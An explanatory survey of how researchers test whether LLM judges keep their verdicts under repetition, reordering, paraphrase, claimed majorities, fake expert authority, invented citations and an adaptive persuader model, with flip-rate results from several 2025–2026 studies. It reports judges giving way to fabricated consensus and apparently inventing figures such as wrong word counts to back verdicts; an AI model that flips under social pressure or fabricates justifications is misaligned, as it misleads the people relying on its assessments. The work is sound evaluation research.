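# Consistency tests for LLM judges under pressure: how they are designed, compared and checked against each other

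## What does it mean for an LLM judge to be consistent under pressure?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades, classifies or compares texts, usually ones written by another language model. It receives the text and a rubric, a written statement of the criteria, and returns a verdict. A pointwise judge labels or scores a single text, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and costly, and because they can change the criteria just by editing the prompt. *Jagged Judges* (Zhao et al., 2026), a study from Meta, describes judges that score benchmarks, classify content in live products and stand in for human raters while developers train new models.

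A consistency test checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when someone asks for it again, cites other people's opposing opinions, or argues against it. The usual way of approving a judge does not check this.

### How developers validate a judge

Before relying on a judge, developers normally compare its verdicts with a golden set, a collection of texts with trusted labels. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in AI agents, is typical. At least two annotators marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third stepped in where they disagreed. The judge matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time.

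Several researchers distrust that kind of figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, object that raw agreement ignores the matches two raters would reach by chance. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that accuracy can favour the wrong judge when one class is rare. In one of their cases, where only 8.3% of the texts broke the rules, the judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's success rates on the two classes instead. These corrections are sensible, but the corrected measure still compares one verdict per item with one label.

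A single verdict per item does not show how easily a judge could have given a different one. If a judge calls a borderline post harmless in 55 of 100 requests and harmful in the other 45, a validation run that asks once records only one of those verdicts. Two judges could also have the same 90% accuracy even if one would keep every verdict after an objection and the other would give up a third of them. *Who Flips?*, a 2026 conference paper, separates accuracy from resistance to objections by presenting a model with an argument for a wrong option only after the model has answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Every challenged answer therefore starts out right, so accuracy cannot account for any difference that then appears between models.

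A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always preferred the first answer would agree with itself perfectly when given the same comparison again. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool for LLM judges, therefore uses both edits that preserve a text's meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that alter the meaning, which should change the score.

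Zhao and colleagues concede that most judges today run once per item and probably never meet an objection, and they consider repetition tests the most relevant for those judges. As an exception, they describe an automated moderation appeal, in which the person affected by a decision, or a language model acting for that person, sends the judge a counterargument. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, add that these judges are conversational systems, so a user can ask them to justify or revise a decision. They reserve the word *stability* for agreement under repeated or neutral requests and *robustness* for resistance to a targeted challenge.

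### Flips, scales and rates

The baseline verdict, which Zhao and colleagues label L0, is the judge's first valid verdict with no pressure applied. A flip is a change from the baseline large enough to count under the study's rule (their own word for it is "wiggle"). For *N* items, with *V*₀(*i*) as the baseline verdict on item *i* and *V*(*i*) as the verdict after the challenge,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[V(i)\neq V_0(i)\right]$$

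The bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. The retention rate is 1 minus the flip rate.

On a binary scale, such as safe or unsafe, any change is a flip. On a Likert scale, which is a graded scale, here from 1 to 5, researchers have to decide how large a change counts. Zhao and colleagues require a move of two or more points, so 4 to 2 counts but 4 to 3 does not. A baseline of 3 therefore flips only if the score goes to 1 or 5. For all other baselines, they call the rule equivalent to crossing the midpoint. That is not quite right, because a move from 5 to 3 is a flip under the two-point rule but only reaches the midpoint.

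Some studies measure flips from a baseline verdict, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines an item's flip rate as 1 minus the share of its most common verdict over repeated trials. If a judge prefers answer A in seven of ten trials and answer B in three, this flip rate is 30%. If an earlier baseline verdict was B, the baseline definition gives 70%, because seven of the ten trials differ from it. Two papers can therefore report different flip rates for the same trials.

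Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next piece of text. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one, so the same request should in principle produce the same verdict, but in practice the verdict can vary. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the zero-temperature request ten times rather than assume that the baseline is the only verdict the judge could have given without pressure.

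This invented example shows how accuracy and flip rate can diverge. Two judges mark the same five exam answers as pass or fail and give identical baseline verdicts. A user then questions each verdict once.

| Answer | Correct mark | Baseline, both judges | Judge A after the challenge | Judge B after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
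| 3 | pass | fail | fail | **pass** |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flip rate | | | 0% | 40% |

Both judges mark four of the five answers correctly before and after the challenge, but Judge B changes two of its verdicts. It switches from a correct mark to a wrong one on answer 2 and from a wrong mark to a correct one on answer 3, so its accuracy stays the same. In general, if a challenge produces *r* flips towards the correct label and *w* flips away from it, accuracy on a binary scale changes by (*r* − *w*)/*N*, while the flip rate is (*r* + *w*)/*N*. The same change in accuracy can therefore occur with different flip rates. A third judge that passed every answer regardless of the challenge would have a flip rate of zero but an accuracy of only 60%.

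Two tests can be compared using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which measures how closely two rankings of the same things agree. Suppose researchers rank five judges by flip rate under one challenge and again under another. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0.9 if only two neighbouring judges swap places, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that the first order does not help predict the second. Because only the order counts, ρ can equal 1 even when every judge flips three times as often under the second challenge. Researchers can also calculate ρ for items instead of judges, to see whether the verdicts that fail one test also tend to fail the other.

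### What a test adds to the judge's input

Consistency tests fall into three kinds according to what they put in front of the judge that was not there before.

A mechanical test gives the judge a second request that adds nothing relevant to the first. The tester repeats the request, swaps the order of two texts, or inserts a string of random characters with an instruction to ignore it. Whether a test is mechanical depends on how the two requests differ, not on what they contain. One of the mechanical tests of Zhao and colleagues presents two opposing arguments in one order and then in the other. Both requests contain the same arguments, so the change of order gives the judge no reason to change its verdict.

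A conformity test adds an opinion or a doubt without a new reason. For example, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) adds a sentence to the original request, claiming that 90% of people believe one answer is better. Dutta and Moharir instead wait until the judge has decided, then tell it that outside experts disagree, again without saying why.

A persuasion test gives the judge a reason for the opposite verdict. *Who Flips?* is close to a pure persuasion test because its protocol separates the argument from overt social pressure. Of the three classes of challenge in Dutta and Moharir, the doubt and authority prompts are conformity tests, and the evidence-based prompts, which present reasoning for one of the two responses, are persuasion tests.

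The division matters because each kind of flip should be interpreted differently, and a single pooled flip rate would hide which kind had occurred. When nothing relevant has changed, a new verdict cannot be a response to evidence. The opinion of a competent, independent reviewer is some evidence about a hard case, although the reviewer in these experiments is usually invented and the judge cannot check. A good argument should lead a judge to change a wrong verdict.

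Real challenges often combine an opinion with reasons, so a single flip rate from a study that uses them cannot show whether the opinion or the reasons changed the judge's verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by computing separate figures for accuracy, *consistency* (the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the same prompt twice) and *robustness* (the share that stay the same after one specific change to the prompt). Each of their tests varies only one cue.

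### The design of *Jagged Judges*

Zhao and colleagues group their tests differently, mainly by the length of the exchange. *Mechanical consistency* covers ten identical repetitions, ten repetitions with a fresh random string in the instructions, and swapping the order of the arguments. *Single-turn conviction* covers one scripted challenge, and *multi-turn persistence* covers up to ten challenges in a row. The first group matches the mechanical tests described above, but the other two mix challenges that only state an opinion with challenges that give reasons, as the six pressure levels show.

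| Level | What the judge receives after its baseline verdict | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1, doubt | A request to reconsider, opening with "Are you sure about that assessment?" | Doubt |
| L2, counterargument | A user's contrary view, with an argument for it | One opinion and one argument |
| L3, expert authority | The contrary conclusion of an expert with 15 years of experience, with the expert's analysis | An expert opinion and one argument |
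| L4, fabricated consensus | The contrary conclusion of three reviewers, normally with an analysis from each | A unanimous group and three arguments |
| L5, rotation | L1 to L4 in random order over ten turns | All of the above |
| L6, adaptive persuader | Messages that another language model writes in reply to the conversation so far, for up to ten turns | New arguments and any other tactic the persuader chooses |

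The experts and reviewers are fictitious, and language models wrote their analyses in advance. L3 and L4 therefore mix social pressure with argument, even though their names suggest social pressure alone. L2 comes closest to a persuasion test with fixed wording, but it also opens with the user's own opinion. Only L1 adds no argument, though on the Likert versions of some tasks it also includes a hint about whether the score should go up or down. L2 and L3 draw on the same pool of arguments, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the expert. L3 and L4 differ in both the number of people and the number of arguments.

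L1 to L4 each run in two forms, as a single challenge and repeated over ten turns. Three of the judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4.1 Reasoning) also wrote the arguments for L2 to L4 and served as persuaders at L6, where they faced every judge, including themselves. In the longer exchanges, the judge replies in ordinary prose, and another model, GPT-5, extracts the current verdict from each reply.

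The full panel has nine judges from four companies: GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok-4.1 and Grok-4.1 Reasoning from xAI, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Zhao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for models that accept that setting and left the others at their defaults.

The texts come from six datasets. For WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF, the judge decides whether a chatbot's replies are safe. The HH-RLHF conversations are ones in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. For ToxiGen, the judge decides whether a statement is toxic, and for MAGE, whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. Paired Prompts contains replies to political prompts and has two rubrics, one for how much a reply hedges and one for whether it refuses.

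A judging task is one combination of dataset, rubric and grading scale. Five datasets each have one rubric and two scales, which gives ten tasks. The sixth, a political dataset called Paired Prompts, has two rubrics and two scales, which gives four more, for a total of 14. Each of the first five datasets supplies 100 items per scale, and Paired Prompts supplies 50 pairs of prompts per rubric. Most items come from the borderline part of their dataset, where judges are most likely to waver. Every dataset except Paired Prompts has correct labels, so its flips can be sorted into corrective ones, which move towards the label, and corrupting ones, which move away from it.

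Newer models have since replaced the nine on the panel. By October 2026, about two months after Zhao and colleagues published, Lukassen and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges. Their tests and metrics differ from those of *Jagged Judges*, so it is unclear from their results whether the newer models would do better or worse on the same six levels.

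## How often do verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed?

The simplest mechanical test is to send a judge the same request several times and compare the verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from questions people had asked chatbots. Two smaller Gemini models each answered every prompt once. For each prompt, the judge then compared the two saved answers ten times at temperature 0, choosing either answer or a tie.

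On 40 of the 50 prompts, the judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs. On the other ten prompts, two runs picked at random disagreed 32.2% of the time, which comes to 6.4% over all 50 prompts. The same model won overall in every run.

Ayyagari calls the 6.4% a flip rate, meaning the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so one dissenting verdict gives 9 disagreeing pairs, or 20%, and an even split gives 25, or 56%. Measuring changes from a baseline verdict sounds different, but the expected result is the same. If a judge returns verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ each time, any two runs disagree with probability

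$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

and it makes no difference whether one of the two runs is the baseline.

In the full study, four judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model, again ten times each. On Arena-Hard, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.71%.

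Most of these flips cancelled out in the totals. Under every judge, each of the ten models either beat the reference model in all ten runs or lost to it in all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced the same top three and top five in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between more than half of the pairs of runs. Noise of this size hardly matters to a developer comparing two clearly unequal models, because the comparison combines hundreds of verdicts. It matters more in a moderation system that acts on a single verdict about each post.

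### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

A judge at temperature 0 is only guaranteed to repeat a verdict if it calculates the same probabilities each time, and on a shared cloud service it may not. Ayyagari gives three possible reasons, all from earlier work on language models in general.

One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Cloud providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions.

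Other customers' requests may also affect the verdict if the judge is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, and which ones it uses can depend on what else is in the batch. Finally, the provider may run the same request on different hardware at different times.

Such tiny differences should matter only when two continuations are almost equally probable. But one different word can change the rest of the judge's explanation and its verdict.

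Ayyagari could observe only the verdicts, not the servers, and presents these causes as hypotheses. A small control experiment in *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) is consistent with them. The researchers ran four small open models on fixed hardware, with settings chosen to make the output repeatable. When they repeated 100 comparisons, no judge changed a verdict. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the way providers run a model, though the result may not carry over to the largest models, since those tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

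Some providers store a response and return it when an identical request arrives, which can also hide variation. Ayyagari did not switch this off, so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Part of the forty-fold gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could come from stored responses rather than a steadier judge.

### Adding a random string

Zhao and colleagues add a random string of 64 letters and digits to the judge's instructions. They estimate that it produces about as much variation as a temperature of 0.5. They prefer it to raising the temperature because more random word choices can break the required output format and lower accuracy.

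However, adding a string is not quite the same as repeating the request. Ayyagari suggests a similar string as a fallback to prevent stored responses, but warns that the measurement then includes some sensitivity to the prompt. The difference between the two tests in *Jagged Judges* is therefore a little hard to interpret, since a provider could also have answered some of the identical requests from storage. It could hardly have done so when each request contained a new string.

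### Swapping arguments and swapping answers

Researchers use "order test" for two different procedures. In one, Zhao and colleagues swap the order of two opposing arguments about a single text, so "safe" and "unsafe" mean the same thing in both requests.

In a pairwise test, the tester swaps the order of the two candidate answers. A judge that tends to favour the first answer will then change its verdict unless one answer is clearly better. Swapping changes far more verdicts than repetition does. When Shaik and colleagues swapped the answers in the same 100 comparisons, where repetition had changed no verdicts, their four judges changed 19, 30, 43 and 47. Run-to-run variation is therefore an unlikely explanation.

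Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found similar rates in a sample of 1,120 pairs. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Their judges could also declare a tie, so a change from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. They collected one verdict in each order, so their measure combines the effect of position with ordinary run-to-run variation, as they acknowledge.

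Small models do not explain the whole gap between the two procedures. Feng and colleagues report that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, in which one model had written all the candidate answers. Zhao and colleagues found that swapping the arguments changed only 3.3% of GPT-5's verdicts. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different texts and possible verdicts. Still, a low rate in one kind of order test is no reason to expect a low rate in the other.

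Ayyagari also swapped the order of answers in a second pilot with 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.86% over ten runs in one order and 2.89% in the other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 6.2% and 7.6%. The same model won overall in both orders, and Ayyagari concludes that position bias does not explain the results for this pair of models. However, the flip rates compare runs within one order, so they do not show how many individual verdicts changed between orders. Many could have changed without altering the overall winner. One of the two models was also clearly stronger, and Ayyagari notes that closer contests might be more sensitive to position.

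Order flips seem to mark the harder comparisons. In the main experiment of Shaik and colleagues, with 534 pairs of answers, the judges' first verdicts matched the reference answer in 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the swap and in 47–51% of those whose verdict flipped. To try to predict flips without running the second comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, the lengths of the answers and similar clues was correct 51% to 78% of the time. The activation-based classifier needs access to a model's internals, so it does not work for judges available only through a provider's service.

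### Results for the nine judges of *Jagged Judges*

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in each mechanical test from *Jagged Judges*, averaged over the six datasets. The last column is the plain average of the three tests.

| Judge | Same request repeated | Random string added | Arguments swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
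| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7 | 11.8 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Only about seven percentage points separate the steadiest judge from the least steady on these tests, so Zhao and colleagues describe the judges as nearly identical. The relative gap is large, though. On plain repetition, Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed its verdict more than ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

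The three judges with the highest averages are also the only three that reasoned at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues left reasoning on for Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models and off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok-4.1, whose repetition rates were 3.1% without reasoning and 11.7% with it. A longer chain of reasoning gives small numerical differences more chances to change the text, which could explain the pattern. Random sampling could also contribute. Some models ran at their default temperature instead of 0, but Zhao and colleagues do not name them. If Grok-4.1 Reasoning was one of them, some of its flips came from random sampling.

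Every judge changed its verdict more often with the random string than under plain repetition. The increase was 4.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.1 for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

The judging task mattered at least as much as the judge. On both versions of the political hedging task, no mechanical test changed more than 0.7% of verdicts. On the binary version of AEGIS, a safety dataset, repetition changed 9.0% of verdicts, the random string 15.1% and the argument swap 5.4%. The argument swap had its largest effect, 10.8%, on the binary version of MAGE, where judges decide whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. Rates were usually lower on the Likert versions, partly because a one-point change does not count as a flip there.

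The repetition rates average 4.9% across the nine judges, but the published rates for the 14 tasks average 4.2%, although both should summarise the same trials. For the other two tests, the averages by judge and by task agree. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall findings, but differences of less than a percentage point between judges deserve little weight.

### Two ways to count ten trials

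A larger uncertainty is what the repetition and random-string percentages count. In a worked example, Zhao and colleagues define the rate as the share of trials whose verdict differs from the baseline. But in the caption to their results by task, they describe it as the rate of "any verdict change" across ten trials, which could mean the share of items whose verdict changed at least once.

In their invented example, a judge assesses five items ten times each, and one of the 50 verdicts differs from its baseline. The rate is 1/50, or 2%, by the first definition and 1/5, or 20%, by the second.

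Let *T* be the share of differing trials and *A* the share of items with at least one differing trial. An item that changes must differ in at least one of its ten trials and at most all ten, so

$$\frac{A}{10}\le T\le A$$

The share of items that ever changed can therefore be anywhere from equal to the share of trials that changed to ten times as large. If the 15.1% for the random string on AEGIS is a share of trials, then at least 15.1% of items changed at some point, and possibly far more. If it is the share of items that ever changed, then as few as 1.5% of trials may have differed.

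Ayyagari reports both kinds of count for real data. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.94% on Arena-Hard, but 12.5% of its 5,000 comparisons changed at least once in ten runs, about two and a half times the flip rate. If the same ratio held for AEGIS, its 15.1% would correspond to about 38% of items if it is a share of trials, or to about 6% of trials if it is a share of items.

The share of trials is more useful for comparing studies because it does not systematically rise with the number of repetitions, whereas the share of items that ever change can only go up as testers add runs. The share of items is also the wrong figure to subtract from the flip rate after a single challenge, because ten repetitions give a verdict ten chances to change and one challenge gives it only one.

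### Is a paraphrase a mechanical change?

Testers can also reword a text or change its layout. *Judge Reliability Harness*, from the RAND Corporation, does both to the response being graded. Its layout tests add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. For the paraphrase test, a language model rewrites the response without changing its meaning. Another test submits identical copies. The researchers ran these tests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Most tests used about ten texts per benchmark.

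They conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. Their averages support this for HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and PERSUADE, a collection of student essays. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to public safety, paraphrases disturbed the judges more. The judges gave the expected verdict for 57.5% of the paraphrased responses, compared with 72.5% to 82.5% of those with a new layout.

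*Judge Reliability Harness* compares each verdict with a target label rather than with the judge's own earlier verdict, so these percentages are not retention rates. A judge that consistently gives an essay a 4 when the target is 5 fails every time without changing its score. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased essays but to only 37.5% of exact copies, which, as a measure of stability, would imply that judges are more consistent when an essay is reworded than when it is unchanged. The sample is also so small that each essay moves a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

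Zhao and colleagues also object to paraphrases because a small change in the wording of a judge's written policy can change what the policy forbids. A rule against "instructions for making a weapon" does not cover a news report about a weapons factory, but a rule against "information about making a weapon" might. A judge that gives different verdicts under the two rules may be reading both correctly. Their random string avoids this problem because it carries no meaning. They contrast it with Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark that uses typos and paraphrases to measure how sensitive language models are to wording, and describe the two approaches as complementary.

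The objection is strongest for rubrics, which *Judge Reliability Harness* does not change. But rewording the graded text can also be a problem. If the task is to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, a language model's paraphrase may change the correct answer. Rewording is almost as problematic in essay grading, because the wording is part of what the judge grades, and arguably so is a tidy layout. The researchers inspected the altered responses for PERSUADE, HarmBench and FORTRESS and saw no need to edit them. That helps, but a reviewer who finds the meaning unchanged may still miss a difference that matters under the rubric.

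Paraphrase tests are still worth keeping, because developers often reword their rubrics and need to know whether a harmless edit will change the results, which tests that use a random string don't measure. But a flip after a paraphrase counts as mechanical only if someone has checked that the correct verdict under the rubric has not changed. Without that check, it is better to report paraphrase results separately from repetition results.

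### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge that passes every repetition test may still have unstable reasons for its verdicts. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of yes-or-no questions. Each judge assessed each document 90 times at temperature 0 and explained its answers. For a given question and document, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average.

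To compare the explanations, Shergadwala extracted the key part of each one, such as a number or a quotation, and used software to group those with the same meaning. Shergadwala then measured stability as the share of runs in the largest group. When the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, that share averaged 19%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer "yes" both times. At most one count can be right, so most runs must have cited a wrong one. The verdict stayed the same only because all the counts fell on the same side of the limit, and it could easily flip for a review of about 200 words.

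Other questions produced much steadier explanations. When the judges checked whether a review mentioned at least two of the employee's projects, the largest group covered 96% of runs, probably because the projects were listed in the material and the judges could quote them. When they assessed whether a career statement felt "action-oriented", the share was 35%. That figure is less worrying than the one for word counts because a judge may quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both can be good evidence of an action-oriented style.

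Shergadwala suspects that the judges invent numbers to support a verdict they would have given anyway. The experiment does not test this, and the judges may just be bad at counting. Either way, it makes sense to follow the recommendation to use ordinary code for word limits and other rules a program can check exactly, and to keep the LLM judge for questions of meaning and style.

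## Do judges give way to other people's opinions?

Conformity tests go back to experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. He asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which people answering alone hardly ever got wrong. Each participant first heard answers from several people working with Asch, who all named the same wrong line in some rounds. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that about 32% of participants' answers followed the group, falling to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer.

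In Asch's line-matching experiments, the right answer was obvious, so he could read a wrong one as conformity. An LLM judge usually faces a harder question. If three reviewers call a borderline reply unsafe, a judge with no strong view either way could reasonably take that into account. A changed verdict in a conformity test is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a wrong answer was in Asch's experiments, particularly on items chosen because they are borderline.

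### Who disagrees, and when

The tester first has to decide whose opinion to show the judge. A bare expression of doubt ("Are you sure?") is attributed to nobody and proposes no verdict. On a binary scale it still implies the only other verdict, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it doesn't indicate whether the score should go up or down. The tester can also claim that an expert disagrees, which suggests the disagreement is competent, or that a majority does, varying the size of the majority and whether anyone dissents from it.

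The tester also decides when to present the opinion. The tester can include it in the original request and compare the verdict with one from a separate request without it. This is closer to Asch's experiments, in which participants heard the others' answers before giving their own. The tester can instead ask for a verdict first and then tell the judge that somebody disagrees, which is closer to an appeal. Lukassen and colleagues use the first method and Zhao and colleagues the second, so their results do not show whether having already given a verdict makes a judge less likely to give way.

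Timing also affects what a flip rate measures. An opinion given after the verdict can always be chosen to oppose it, but an opinion in the original request backs a fixed answer, which the judge may have preferred anyway. Suppose a judge prefers the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and the tester then reruns the test with a claim in each request that most people prefer the worse answer. The claim opposes the judge's first verdict only in those 80 pairs. If eight of those verdicts change, the flip rate is 8% across all pairs but 10% across the pairs where the claim opposed the judge.

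### A claimed majority

CALM, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, tests LLM judges for twelve biases. In its bandwagon test, which is a conformity test, the judge compares two answers to a question. The answers are followed by a claim such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question". The claimed majority is 60, 70, 80 or 90%.

Lukassen and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 on two of CALM's original judges from 2024 and five LLM judges from 2026. They used 439 questions from a public dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and always told the judge that the majority favoured the rejected one. They also shuffled the order of the answers, because CALM's released data always put the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. The prompt told the judges to ignore the order and length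 of the answers and the assistants' names, but did not mention popularity.

LLM judges change some verdicts even when nobody adds a claim. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts when the prompt included the majority sentence and 9% when it received the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to get the excess flip rate, which attributes 3 percentage points to the claim. The table gives this rate for each judge, followed by results from the authority test, in which one of the answers includes an invented citation.

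| LLM judge | Excess flips per 100 under a claimed majority | Accuracy without a citation | Accuracy, citation on the worse answer | Accuracy, citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 15 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3 | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
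| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above five flips per 100. When judges are told that a majority holds a certain opinion, only GPT-3.5 Turbo meets this condition. Four of the five judges of 2026 still show an effect too large to attribute to chance, but their intervals include five flips per 100. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, shows no detectable effect.

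The size of the majority made a modest difference. When the claimed majority rose from 60% to 90%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's retention rate fell from 86% to 75%, while the median for the 2026 judges fell from 93% to 89%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. The largest majority still left one person in ten dissenting, so the test does not show the effect of a unanimous group.

### An invented citation

In CALM's authority test, the tester adds a made-up source to one of the two answers, but nobody comments on the verdict. The source is a book, a web address, or a quotation attributed to a famous politician or scientist. In one example, a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela supports the claim that a young bird's last step is to leave the nest.

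GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with such citations, and the other six judges favoured answers without them. The effect was strongest in GPT-6.1 Sol, whose accuracy rose from 59% to 94% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 27% when it was on the better one. The rise did not reflect better judgement, because GPT-6.1 Sol was responding to the citation rather than the quality of the answers. CALM's examples put the citation only on the worse answer, which makes a judge biased against citations look unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also tested it on the better answer and found 26 to 35 excess flips per 100 among the 2026 judges, compared with 9 to 32 when it was on the worse answer.

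It is unclear whether this is a fault, because the citations are fake and an answer with a fabricated reference is arguably worse. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle the matter. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether judges defer to experts, since a dubious quotation inside the text the judge is grading differs from an expert who disagrees with the verdict.

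### Typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models. These models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so their results should not be averaged with those of LLM judges.

Most of the eight older judges were more susceptible to the majority claim than the LLM judges of 2026. By the same rule, five of the eight had a bandwagon bias, and all eight kept fewer verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%. Like the newer judges, they penalized citations.

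Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as an LLM judge. Under the majority claim, Qwen had 6 excess flips per 100, Perplexity Decider 26 and Clef 27. The difference could come from the extra training, the different form of the request or the missing explanation, which the experiment cannot separate. Whatever the cause, a developer who replaces an LLM judge with a typed decision model built on it may get a judge that gives way to opinions more often.

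### Does reasoning protect a judge?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which might help them dismiss an irrelevant opinion. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B with the ordinary version. The models judged pairs of answers from four preference datasets. In the bandwagon test, the prompt falsely claimed that the majority favoured the wrong answer.

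Averaged over the four datasets, the claim lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 by 32.5 points and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 20.5. Ordinary Llama lost 36.5 points and its reasoning version 27.8. The reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, although Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to the bandwagon effect. Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat, but it did not make either model safe. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost only 7.3 points, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

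Wang and colleagues also had the models choose among ten options in questions on maths, chemistry, history and psychology, which is closer to answering than to judging. The majority claim barely changed average accuracy, but it was followed by many changed choices. GPT-4o changed 37% of its maths answers while its accuracy rose by one point. The temperature was 0.7 and there was no repetition baseline, so it is impossible to tell how many of those answers would have changed anyway. Accuracy was unstable even without any added opinion. The reasoning version of Llama got 37% of the maths questions right before the bandwagon test and 57% before the authority test.

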